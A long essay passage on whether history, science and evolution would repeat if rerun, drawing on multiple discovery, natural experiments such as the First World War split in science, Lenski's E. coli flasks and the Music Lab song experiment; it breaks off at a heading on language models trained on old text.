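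Vertebrates and octopuses both have camera eyes, but the details differ. In a vertebrate's eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. In an octopus's eye, the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. If the outcome is described more broadly, as any light-sensitive organ, there are far more cases. The biologists Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr estimated in 1977 that such organs had evolved independently at least forty times. Most animal species with eyes are insects and their relatives, which mainly have compound eyes made of many small units. So if evolution were replayed, it would very probably produce eyes of some sort. Camera eyes would be likely, but the vertebrate eye with its blind spot would be unlikely.

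Philosophers of biology, including Kim Sterelny and Russell Powell, have traced much of the dispute to this difference. Gould was mostly talking about particular lineages, and Conway Morris about types of solution. Both could be right about a replay of evolution that produced no vertebrates but did produce some other animal whose eyes have lenses.

Agreeing on how precisely to describe the outcome would not end the dispute. Even if asked only whether some animal that talks and makes complex tools would have evolved, Gould and Conway Morris would have given very different answers. We would also have to ask whether the repeated cases were independent, since all the eyes inherited the same family of light-sensitive proteins. Biologists can rerun evolution on a small scale in the laboratory, but they too have to decide what counts as the same outcome.

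### Choosing the grain, and the date

Anyone who chooses how precisely to describe an outcome after seeing it can make it look as inevitable or as accidental as they like, just as we could with the urn that settled at 82%. We should therefore fix the description before looking. Historians already know what happened, but they can instead use a description that somebody might have written beforehand. In 1870 a telegraph engineer could have written "a device that carries speech along a wire", but not "Bell's patent of 7 March 1876".

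How we describe an outcome should depend on the question we are asking. We can treat two histories as the same outcome if the difference between them would not change the answer. Whether Bell or Gray had the telephone patent mattered a great deal to their investors, but it makes no difference if we want to know whether people would have talked over long distances. For energy conservation, an engineer who wanted to know how much work a ton of coal could ideally do needed the exchange rate between heat and work, which eight of Kuhn's twelve had addressed in some form. Whether nineteenth-century physicists would have organised their subject around energy is a question about the general principle, for which Kuhn had at most four candidates.

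Functional equivalence is this rule applied to discoveries. The rule is hard to follow because we do not always know in advance which differences will matter. In 1955 two kinds of reactor might have seemed equivalent as sources of electricity, but they differed in how they could fail and in how easily a government could use them to make plutonium for bombs.

The answer also depends on how precisely the date is specified. Clancy's calculation uses a constant yearly chance of discovery, so it gives very different answers for periods of different lengths, even when all the prerequisites are in place.

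| Chance per year | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99.997% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 39% |

A discovery with a 2% chance per year is likely to come within a century but unlikely to come within five years. Freud once imagined that science would ignore him and that someone else would "infallibly" find the same things some decades later. He may have been right, but the later discovery would not have helped patients in the meantime. Some mathematics takes more than a century to be rediscovered. Whitty mentions the classification of certain regular tilings of the plane, which Kepler published in 1619 and which was apparently rediscovered in 1887, 1905 and 1907. The 1905 and 1907 rediscoveries would count as a multiple, but the first came 268 years after Kepler's publication.

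Whether discoveries count as simultaneous also depends on the dates chosen. Kipnis (2014), in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, describes Kuhn's twelve as making their discovery between 1830 and 1850, whereas Bowler and Morus give a span of about thirty years from the mid-1820s. The shorter period leaves out Carnot's book. Some discoveries cannot be dated exactly. Kuhn thought that oxygen was discovered between 1774 and about 1777, but that naming the day would be arbitrary because finding the gas and understanding it took several steps. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether oxygen would have been discovered two months later in a different history.

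In other cases, a few years can matter enormously. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and almost certainly split some of its atoms, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone pursued the idea. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found chemical evidence of nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Someone would very probably have discovered fission within a few decades of 1932, when James Chadwick identified the neutron. But if Fermi had recognised it in 1934, several governments could have started work on an atomic bomb five years before the Second World War, and nobody knows which would have finished first.

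## Separated societies, divided science and early deaths as natural experiments

Nobody can rerun the 1930s to find out which country would have finished the atomic bomb first. But past events sometimes come close to a second run, or provide a real disruption to compare with imagined ones. Rising seas cut the peoples of the Americas off from Eurasia for more than ten thousand years. The First World War and the Cold War kept scientists from reading one another's work, and leading researchers have died with their projects unfinished. Economists call such events natural experiments because they change conditions for some people but not others, which allows a comparison even though nobody planned a test.

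### The Americas and Eurasia

People reached the Americas from north-east Asia at least 15,000 years ago. The sea later covered the land between Siberia and Alaska, and from then until 1492 people in the Americas had very little contact with the rest of the world. When the Spaniards arrived in Mexico, they found farms, cities, kings, tax collectors and books.

According to the paper *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people in about a dozen regions of the Old and New Worlds independently domesticated plants and animals and settled in farming villages. Cities later developed in many of these regions through rather similar steps. *The Emergence of Cities, States, and Complex Societies after 3500 BCE*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, traces every complex society in history to six original ones, which arose largely independently. The Americas had two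 early centres, in Mesoamerica (Mexico and its southern neighbours) and in the Andes. Mesoamericans also invented writing without having seen a Mesopotamian or Chinese script.

The independent rise of cities in the Americas is much better evidence for inevitability than a list of multiples. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus, whereas the builders of the first Mexican cities could not have heard of Babylon. There is also no selection effect, because Eurasian historians could have asked the question even if the Americas had never had cities. Suppose we began by thinking that a separate population's chance of building states was equally likely to be 90% or 10%. Finding states in the Americas would then favour 90% by nine to one. It would favour 90% over 50% by less than two to one, and one extra case can do little more than that.

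Australia is weaker evidence that history would have turned out the same. People had lived there for some 50,000 years when the British arrived in 1788, but they had built no cities or states. Australia had few plants and animals suited to farming, so the convergence elsewhere probably depended on local conditions that a separate population might easily have lacked.

The dozen origins of farming were also less independent than they look, because all of them came after the end of the last Ice Age, when the climate settled on every continent at once. If the climate had stayed unstable, there might have been no farming anywhere.

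Most of the similarities are coarse. Productive farming, large populations, cities, rulers and unequal wealth usually appeared together, though not always. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) sorted 271 past societies from around the world by their recorded characteristics and found two broad types, with five smaller groups inside them. But if nearly all complex societies descend from six, the sample contains far fewer than 271 independent cases. The method also affects how much convergence people find. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, describes work that reduces many indicators to a single scale of complexity. On such a scale, the Aztec and Spanish empires could score similarly despite having different gods, crops and laws.

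### Wheels, alphabets and knotted cords

Mesoamerican potters put wheels on small clay animals, but no pre-Columbian society is known to have used wheeled transport. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which uses Cortés's encounter with the Aztecs in an argument about AI, lists the wheel among the things that separated civilisations invented independently, which is true only of wheeled toys.

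A cart is of little use without an animal to pull it. Horses had died out in the Americas by about ten thousand years ago, and llamas can carry a load but are too small to haul a wagon. So the idea of the wheel occurred to people on both sides of the Atlantic, and a missing prerequisite kept it from becoming a means of transport on one of them. If horses had survived in the Americas, or died out in Eurasia as well, the comparison might have come out differently. (Eurasians also had oxen.)

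No American society had an alphabet either, but that is weaker evidence of a difference between the hemispheres, because people seem to have invented the alphabet only once in Eurasia. Nearly all alphabets descend from a script that speakers of a Semitic language devised in or near Egypt almost four thousand years ago. China had writing for three thousand years without inventing one. Americans might also have invented alphabets and carts after 1492 if Europeans had not ended their isolation.

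The Inka, who ruled the Andes when the Spaniards came, governed millions of people without writing in the usual sense. Their officials kept records on *khipus* (or quipus), bundles of cords in which the type and position of each knot stood for a number. A khipu could record how many people lived in a province and what they owed. Scholars disagree about whether some khipus also recorded stories or names.

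Whether the Andes converged with Mesopotamia therefore depends on how broadly the outcome is described. Both developed a durable way for a state to keep accounts, but the Andes may not have developed signs that could record any spoken sentence. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, provide some support for using the broader description. Because societies with common ancestors are not independent cases, Opie and Atkinson placed 868 cultures on a family tree of languages and used it to estimate the order in which different practices appeared. Growing cereals most likely came before states and made taxation more likely to follow, and writing more often emerged in societies that raised taxes. If rulers first wanted writing to keep track of taxes, a khipu served the same purpose. Opie and Atkinson also found that intensive farming, which many scholars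 have treated as a cause of states, was as likely to have been a result of them.

Eurasians and Americans began with much in common. They were the same species, with the same brains and capacity for language. The first Americans brought fire, stone tools and the skills to live through an Arctic winter. Their dogs descended from Eurasian dogs, so they already had one tame animal to learn from. Comparing the two populations can suggest what people like these tend to do in a warm and stable climate, but not how likely such people were to evolve.

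### Science divided by the First World War

In August 1914 the war split the scientific world in two, with German, Austrian and Hungarian scientists on one side and British and French scientists, later joined by Americans, on the other. After the armistice, Allied scientists excluded their former enemies from international organisations and most conferences until 1926. Germany sent 174 delegates to the mathematicians' congress in 1908, none in 1920 or 1924, when the organisers invited no Germans, and 106 in 1928.

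Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the First World War's division of science to study what happens when scientists lose access to one another's work. To check that the war had disrupted journal deliveries, they looked up the entry stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each issue. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, while the main French journal took 45.

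They then examined the references in 35,126 papers published between 1905 and 1930, counting only those to work from the preceding five years. After 1914, references to the other side's research fell by about 85% relative to references to research from home.

The fall was smaller than this number suggests. Iaria and colleagues measured how far the other side's share of references fell relative to the home share, and divided this by the other side's prewar share. If the other side loses ten percentage points and home gains ten, the method counts a fall of twenty. This is how it can produce a fall of 131% for references to the most highly cited 1% of research. Since the shares for home, allies and the other side add up to roughly 100%, we can calculate the shares from the yearly estimates. The other side's research made up about 26% of recent references before the war and about 7% at the end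 of it, a drop of around 70%. Averaged over 1914 to 1930, the share was about half its prewar level.

Scientists were more likely unaware of their enemies' new papers than refusing to cite them out of anger, because references to enemy research from before the war did not fall. The results also hardly changed when Iaria and colleagues left out the chemists, who had the most reason to be angry because both sides had recruited them to develop poison gas.

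The two sides also began to work on different topics. Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of papers, all translated into English, using a technique that learns which words tend to appear in similar contexts. A title containing "manifold" therefore counts as close to one containing "topology". For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from home, from an allied country and from the enemy. After 1914, similarity to enemy papers fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to home papers. If the scores follow a bell curve, that fall would move a paper from the 50th percentile to about the 32nd. Papers from neutral countries showed no such change.

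Clancy reads the yearly figures as showing that the divergence grew each year until the war ended and then stopped growing. The gap averaged 0.46 during the war and 0.53 during the boycott, and similarity did not return to its prewar level until 1930.

A divergence in titles is weaker evidence against inevitability than it may seem. British and German scientists may have been heading toward different sciences, or they may have been making the same discoveries in a different order. Two students who work through the same textbook from opposite ends hand in different homework during the year but finish the same exercises. Contact resumed before anyone could tell which was happening, and by 1930 the scientists' topics may have become similar again because they were reading each other's work.

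Comparing fields gives firmer evidence. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' references to the best recent research were to work from the other side, mostly German, because Germany led the world in biochemistry. American biologists relied more on American work. Iaria and colleagues estimate that after 1914 the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers than they would have if the war had affected them only as much as it affected the biologists. In general, scientists who had relied on the enemy's best work published less after 1914, did less work of the kind that led to Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The losses were at least twice as large for those who relied on the top 1% of foreign research as for those who relied on the top 3%.

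The war therefore damaged a prerequisite for discovery. Biochemists in New York still had their laboratories, training and colleagues, but they discovered less because they lost prompt access to a few dozen good German papers a year. Counting co-discoverers before 1914 would not have revealed this dependence, because they were all reading the same journals.

### Soviet and American mathematics

The separation between Soviet and Western mathematicians was looser but lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), date it from 1922 to 1992, though it was much stricter in some decades than in others. The Soviet authorities opened letters, controlled travel, and required permission to publish abroad. In 1936 *Pravda* attacked the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his best results for foreign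 journals. Luzin survived, but Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost entirely in Russian.

By the 1980s American and Soviet mathematicians had specialised in quite different subjects. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics. The two most popular Soviet fields were branches of differential equations, while the two most popular American fields were statistics and operations research. Quantum theory came third in both countries, though, with a similar share of papers.

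Borjas and Doran attribute the differences mainly to what they call history dependence. From the 1930s Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted gifted students such as Vladimir Arnold, who founded symplectic topology. The United States had no comparable figure, and Americans did much less work in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. In the 1950s John Milnor and Raoul Bott did something similar for the topology of manifolds in America, and the Soviet Union never caught up.

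If this is right, a field's size in a whole country could depend on whether one person happened to work there. But some of the differences had more systematic causes. Soviet institutes had less money for computers, which held back computer science. Lawrence Shepp, an American who knew Soviet mathematicians during the Cold War, told Borjas and Doran that the Soviets avoided statistics because handling sensitive data was politically dangerous. With only two countries to compare, nobody can separate Kolmogorov's influence from the effects of everything else that differed between the two countries.

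When the barriers came down, American mathematicians learned of Soviet work they had missed. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. In about 1990 he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar problems. "It was a whole new world I had access to," Diaconis told the *New York Times*. After 1990 the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Citations to Soviet papers from before the collapse also rose to about 40% above their earlier trend, so the Americans were catching up on old results too.

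Many of those old results had been available in English for years. American institutions had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but few people read the translations. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite launched the previous August had found a new radiation belt around the earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations of the reports had appeared in 1960 and 1961.

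The Americans rediscovered the radiation belt about two years after the Soviet Union found it, without using the Soviet reports, as one would expect once both countries were sending instruments into space. But they had not solved Diaconis's problem after twenty years. We can't tell from two anecdotes which outcome is more typical. At the rediscovery rates of 2–3% a year that Clancy derives from papers in general, complete isolation would have left most Soviet results unknown in America.

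Complete isolation might still have done little harm to the most important results. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the arrival of Soviet mathematicians greatly increased the total output of mathematics in America. Clancy suggests that the best ideas may already have crossed the Iron Curtain, or that Americans may have found them independently. Borjas and Doran stress another possible reason, the limited number of university posts and journal pages. Americans whose research resembled Soviet work became less productive after the émigrés arrived, because they had to compete with the newcomers for jobs and attention.

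Clancy suggests a test that could distinguish between these explanations. It would count how many of the hundred most cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West had an American counterpart. This would measure how often important mathematics was duplicated across a real division between two groups. Someone would have to judge whether two theorems were the same, and translated papers that nobody had read would be hard to classify, but the result would be more useful than any further list of multiples.

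### When a leading scientist dies

Kroeber imagined Darwin and Wallace dying young. Pierre Azoulay and other economists have studied what happened after real deaths among American researchers in medicine and biology, whose careers are easy to follow through grants and publications.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent scientists who had died suddenly while still active, at 67 or younger. These scientists had worked with 47 co-authors each on average. To estimate how the co-authors' careers would have gone without the death, they matched each co-author with a scientist who had a similar publication record up to that point and whose own eminent collaborator had not died. After the death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

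The fall was larger for co-authors who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's own, but no larger when the dead scientist had been well connected to the agency that funds most American medical research. The co-authors therefore seem to have lost a source of ideas and not just an influential friend. Nobody in their circle fully replaced the dead scientist, so the individual did matter to close colleagues.

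Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied how 452 deaths of leading scientists, including deaths after long illness, affected the research areas they had worked in. They used a database that groups papers by content to identify 3,076 small research areas, and matched these with 31,142 similar areas in which the leading scientist had lived. After a death, the number of papers by former collaborators in the area fell by 20.7%, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the increase by others more than made up for the drop. Total output rose by about 5%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

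The newcomers were mostly outsiders who had published little or nothing in the area before. They wrote on its main topics, but drew on a different literature, cited newer work, and relied less on the dead scientist's papers. Papers by non-collaborators that ended up in the most cited 1% of the medical literature became about 38% more common, while the number of little-cited ones hardly changed. Azoulay and colleagues describe a shift in the field's focus, but found no sign that these papers overturned the field's accepted views.

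Very few of the eminent scientists could have kept outsiders away. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge grant applications, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a famous person. The increase was about 13% after the deaths of the more cited half of the scientists and too small to distinguish from zero after the others.

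Kroeber was partly right, then. The death of a leading scientist did not stop work on the subject, and the number of papers published about it changed remarkably little. But Kroeber expected others to do the dead scientist's work, and the outsiders did somewhat different work, using different sources. They also came because that scientist had died. Had the scientist lived to 85, some of the most cited papers in the field might not exist.

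Among these four cases, the early deaths are the strongest evidence about small perturbations. There are hundreds of them across nearly three decades and many subjects, so one death rarely has anything to do with another, and each has a comparison group. But they are weak evidence about what a field would be like if its leading scientist had never lived, because the median scientist in the 2019 sample died at 61, after publishing well over a hundred papers, all of which remained available. In a passage that Borjas and Doran quote, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang admitted that they could think of "no experiment, natural or otherwise" that would reveal what a field had gained while such a person was alive.

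### What both sides kept

The four cases seem to conflict. Peoples separated for more than ten thousand years built very similar societies, while chemists and physicists separated for a few years began working on different problems.

| Case | Length of the separation | Result | What both groups still had |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas and Eurasia | More than 10,000 years | Farming, cities and states in both | Language, early tools, dogs and the same change of climate |
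| The First World War and the boycott | 12 years | Topics diverged within a few years | All science published before 1914 |
| Soviet and American mathematics | About 70 years, with many leaks | Different specialisms, and results unknown to the other side | Mathematics up to the 1920s and some later translations |
| Deaths of life scientists | Permanent loss of one person | Same subjects, new people and sources | The dead scientist's published work, and the same journals and funders |

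Much of the disagreement comes from how finely the studies compare outcomes. If Iaria and colleagues had asked only whether Britain and Germany both still had working physicists in 1918, they would have found convergence. If archaeologists compared Mesoamerican and Mesopotamian texts as closely as Iaria and colleagues compared titles, they would find almost nothing in common. The results fit together if societies and sciences tend to reach the same broad outcomes by different detailed routes, as Clancy's picture of a robust trunk and fragile twigs suggests. But nobody has shown that the differences of 1918 would have faded if the split had lasted. They might instead have built up until the two sides' science was substantially different, just as an early draw permanently shifts the proportions in Pólya's urn.

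None of the four cases shows what would have happened without the things both groups already had. Like co-discoverers, the groups shared prerequisites, so a second group's success is evidence only about the steps after the separation. If British and German science had stayed identical throughout the war, that would have been excellent evidence that science in 1918 followed reliably from science in 1914, but no evidence that Europe was bound to have universities, journals and a theory of electromagnetism by 1914.

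Scientists in both camps went on citing each other's prewar papers as before, which rules out hostility as the main reason for the missing citations. It also shows that the two camps still drew on the same earlier science. Arnold's early fame came from a problem that the German mathematician David Hilbert had set in 1900, before the Soviet Union existed, and mathematicians everywhere knew his list of problems.

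The earlier two societies separated, the more developments a comparison between them can test. Americans and Eurasians separated before either had farming, writing or states, so comparing them can provide evidence about all three. In principle, the comparison could also have tested modern science. By 1500 Mesoamericans had a written numeral for zero and had tracked Venus for centuries, but neither they nor Europeans yet had organised experimental science. Within a few decades the Spaniards had conquered the Aztecs and the Inka and burned most of the Mesoamerican books, ending the chance to see whether such a science would develop there independently. No other population had developed so far after so long a separation.

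## Experiments that run the same history many times

Experimenters can copy one population, start every copy from the same state, and keep the copies apart for as long as they like. Biologists have done this with bacteria since 1988, and sociologists have done it with teenagers choosing songs. More recently, people have tried something related with language models trained only on old text.

### Twelve flasks

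In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain, each in its own flask. Every day since then, someone has moved a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria reproduce for six or seven generations until the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. The bacteria survive freezing, so researchers can thaw an old sample and rerun evolution from that point. The experiment has passed 80,000 generations, according to Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*. Michigan State University (2025) reports that the experiment has returned to the university with its present leader, Jeffrey Barrick.

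The twelve populations have mostly evolved in the same direction. All of them grow much faster on glucose than their ancestor did and have larger cells. Mutations have accumulated in many of the same genes, but the exact mutations almost always differ. Only half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates.

Bacteria in only one of the flasks have evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present. *E. coli* normally can't do this, and microbiologists have long used this inability to help define the species. The liquid contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose because biochemists devised the recipe in 1950 for isolating mutants with penicillin, which worked better with extra citrate. In January 2003 one flask turned unusually cloudy. The laboratory suspected contamination, ended the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Three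 weeks later the flask turned cloudy again. Tests showed that the bacteria were descendants of the original strain and were growing on citrate. The earliest such cells in the frozen samples date from around generation 31,500.

Someone who had kept only one of the twelve flasks might have concluded that bacteria surrounded by citrate were bound to evolve the ability to use it eventually, or that they never could, depending on whether it was this flask or one of the others.

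### Starting again from the freezer

The long delay had two likely explanations. The ability might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any flask, or it might have required an earlier mutation that only this population had acquired. In the first case, bacteria from any date should be equally likely to evolve the ability again, but in the second, bacteria from later dates should succeed more often.

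Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported the test in 2008. They thawed bacteria from many points in the flask's history, choosing only cells that could not yet use citrate. In the first experiment they started 72 new populations and kept them under the original routine for about 3,700 generations, which took a year and a half. In the second and third they spread large numbers of cells on plates with citrate as food and waited six to eight weeks. The table groups their counts by the age of the starting bacteria.

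| Starting bacteria taken from | New populations | First set of plates | Second set of plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor to generation 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| Generations 20,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 1,200 |
| Generations 30,500 to 32,500 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 4 of 800 |

Bacteria from the first 15,000 generations failed in all 852 attempts, while those from the last 2,000 generations succeeded in 13 of 980. Blount, Borland and Lenski calculated that if age made no difference, the three experiments together would give results this lopsided less than once in ten thousand times. The largest experiment gave the weakest evidence on its own, partly because one strain from generation 20,000 succeeded twice. If age made no difference, results as lopsided as those in that experiment would occur about 8% of the time.

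So some earlier change, present by generation 20,000, had made the ability easier to evolve. That change was a prerequisite in the same sense as Malthus's essay, and eleven flasks may have lacked it. Even with it, only about one attempt in 75 succeeded, so the ability could evolve again but was unlikely to in any one attempt.

The replays can also show roughly when an outcome became more likely, which a list of co-discoverers can't do. If historians could restart Europe from 1750, 1800 and 1850, they would learn more about when the discovery of natural selection became likely than they can from Darwin's and Wallace's 1858 papers.

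Later work complicated the idea of a single enabling mutation. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) identified the final step as the duplication of a stretch of DNA, which put a silent gene for importing citrate next to a switch that works when oxygen is present. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018), Leon, D'Alton and colleagues inserted an equivalent of this mutation into older strains and made each altered strain compete with an otherwise matching one.

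The mutation seemed to raise the original ancestor's fitness by about 1%, which is close to the smallest difference the method can detect. It raised fitness by only about 2% in the strain where it arose. It was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from the years between these two, and in five of those 11 it reduced fitness by more than 20%.

Leon and colleagues conclude that competition at first kept the ability to use citrate from evolving. Early in the experiment, other mutations brought much bigger gains on glucose, so the descendants of a cell slightly better at using citrate would have died out before they could improve. The population then acquired mutations that made the citrate step harmful, and later ones that removed the harm. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* connects the later mutations to the bacteria's adaptation to acetate, a waste product that other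 cells release. By then large gains on glucose had become rare, and a weak citrate user could last long enough to get better.

The prerequisite was therefore partly a lack of better alternatives. Similarly, researchers may leave a line of work that produces results slowly for one that produces them at once, even though all the knowledge the slower work needs is available. Counting what the discoverers knew would miss this kind of prerequisite.

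### Changing the recipe

The microbiologists Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde deny that the result was contingent at all. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), they point out that Barry Hall obtained citrate-using *E. coli* in 14 days in 1982. When their own group gave bacteria citrate as the only source of carbon, the ability evolved within 12 to 100 generations. It also evolved within a week or two when they followed Lenski's procedure but moved the bacteria to fresh liquid weekly instead of daily, which gave cells that could use citrate only weakly more time to benefit from it. The mutations were of the same kind as those in Lenski's flask.

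They also used a different strain. Lenski's lacks a working copy of a gene that helps *E. coli* recover succinate, a compound the cell must expel to bring citrate in. Minnich and Hovde think that if he had chosen their strain in 1988, the bacteria in all twelve flasks would probably have evolved the ability to use citrate quickly.

Lenski and others reply that these experiments have no bearing on what happened under his conditions. I think the two sides are mostly talking about different changes to the experiment. Citrate use is an easy outcome that many histories would reach if the food, timetable and strain can change, but it is contingent if only the mutations vary. The choice of strain in 1988 was also an earlier contingency, since it may have decided whether the ability would take weeks or decades to evolve.

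Minnich and Hovde argue that the ability appeared when one would expect. They estimate that about one cell in 10^14 would acquire both necessary mutations, and that about 10^14 cells had lived in the flask by generation 33,000. At that rate, each flask should have produced about two such cells by generation 65,000, and the chance that none of the other eleven flasks had produced any would be e^(−22), or less than one in three billion. Either the mutations are rarer than that, or most cells that had them died out, as Leon and colleagues suggest. If the mutations were ten times rarer than estimated, eleven failures would be unremarkable, with a chance of about 11%. But rarity alone would not explain why the replays succeeded mainly from late ancestors.

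### Fifty-one replay studies

One trait in one species is limited evidence about evolution in general. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews 51 laboratory studies of 17 species, including bacteria, viruses and yeasts. Most of the studies started identical populations in identical conditions to see whether they stayed alike. Fourteen gave populations different histories and then moved them to a common environment, and five restarted evolution from stored samples.

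Populations that started out identical usually evolved in broadly similar ways. Differences between them were clearer in particular traits than in overall fitness, and clearer still in the mutations behind those traits. Populations that seemed equally fit in their own environment often performed quite differently in a new one, so differences that had not mattered before could become important.

Different histories sometimes converged. In one early study, Michael Travisano and colleagues took a strain from each of Lenski's flasks after 2,000 generations and let three copies of each evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose, another sugar. The strains' fitness on maltose was very unequal at first and nearly equal by the end. But Blount and colleagues found that convergence was less likely when populations had been separated for longer or had lived in more different environments.

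Early fitness can be a poor guide to which outcome is likely. In another study, two lineages competed in one of Lenski's flasks, and the eventual winner was at first less fit than its rival. Replays from stored bacteria showed that it won because it was more likely to acquire further mutations with large benefits, so the outcome was fairly predictable from the genes.

Newer experiments show the same general pattern. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* compares two yeasts over 10,000 generations and reports that fitness in such experiments rises reproducibly, while the exact mutations and their order are typically unpredictable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* found both great similarity between populations and frequent contingency, meaning that a mutation was often useful only after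 another had occurred. Both can be true because if every population acquires the first mutation, the second can depend on it completely and still appear every time.

Evolution in the wild has run for longer than any experiment, but it is less well recorded. Blount and colleagues note that sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but nobody knows how many other predators faced the same conditions without evolving them. A list of convergent species, like Merton's list, therefore can't show how often the same conditions lead to the same result. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and its birds, insects and bats did not evolve into a close copy of the animal life found elsewhere.

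The repeatability figures cannot be applied directly to human history. Natural selection favours faster growth in every flask, and Blount and colleagues say that human history has no clear counterpart. Competition between technologies may be a partial counterpart, because customers and armies tend to abandon designs that work badly. The method of asking from which date an outcome recurs still applies to history, as does the warning that a rare outcome can look like a law when there is only one run.

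### Eight charts for the same songs

Lenski's bacteria could not observe other flasks or choose to imitate their neighbours, but people imitate each other constantly, which can make their histories diverge in ways that bacterial histories don't. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how much divergence imitation causes.

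An online experiment called Music Lab had 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers. They could listen to any of 48 songs by little-known bands, rate the ones they heard, and download them free. The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. People in one group saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the other eight groups, which the researchers called worlds, people also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero, so the eight worlds were eight histories with the same songs and the same sort of people.

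The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If m_i is the share of all downloads that went to song i, then

G = Σ_i Σ_j |m_i − m_j| / (2 × 48)

where the sums run over all 48 songs. G is 0 if every song has the same share and 47/48 if one song takes everything.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. A song with 8% of the downloads in four worlds and 2% in the other four differs by six percentage points in 16 pairs, so its unpredictability is 16 × 6 / 28, or about 3.4 points. The figure for the whole market is the average over all the songs. Shares would differ a little by chance even if nobody influenced anyone, so the researchers also randomly split the independent group in half many times and measured the differences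 between the halves.

They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order, then with the songs in a column ranked by downloads, which made popularity much more noticeable. Both times, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and it was less predictable. Both effects were stronger in the second version. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, each early choice also makes the same choice more likely later.

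Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured a song's quality by its share in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, was 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the top five in quality had about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five in a given world, about five times the chance of a song picked at random.

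If the experiment had run only one world, a critic could have explained every hit by its tune or its singer, and nothing in the chart would have contradicted the explanation. Having 48 songs would not have helped, just as having 264 multiples from one history does not show what early changes to that history would have done. Only the comparison with the other seven worlds showed that "Lockdown" came first largely by luck.

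In a follow-up experiment with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) let a song chart develop and then reversed it for new visitors, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became partly real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. In 2019 the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed experiments of this kind and found that better options gained ground on average, even after a badly distorted start. Early luck may therefore have a smaller lasting effect than the first Music Lab results suggest, at least where people can judge quality for themselves.

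Music Lab is most relevant to questions about which of several available options people will adopt. Light water and graphite reactors both existed in the 1950s, and Mendel's paper existed in 1866, but how many people took them up depended partly on how many already had. The experiment provides no evidence about whether the reactors or the paper would have existed at all, because the researchers gave every world the same 48 songs.

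Science may also be more predictable than a song chart. A listener who downloads a bad song for free loses almost nothing, while an engineer who relies on a false theory may build a bridge that collapses. Scientists can also test theories in ways that don't depend on taste. On the other hand, Music Lab lasted only weeks, and each visitor made only a few choices. In science, popularity also brings money and students, which can improve the popular theory while its rival goes undeveloped. I would guess that chance affects which problems people work on more than whether a true result survives, but the experiment can't settle that.

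### Language models trained on old text

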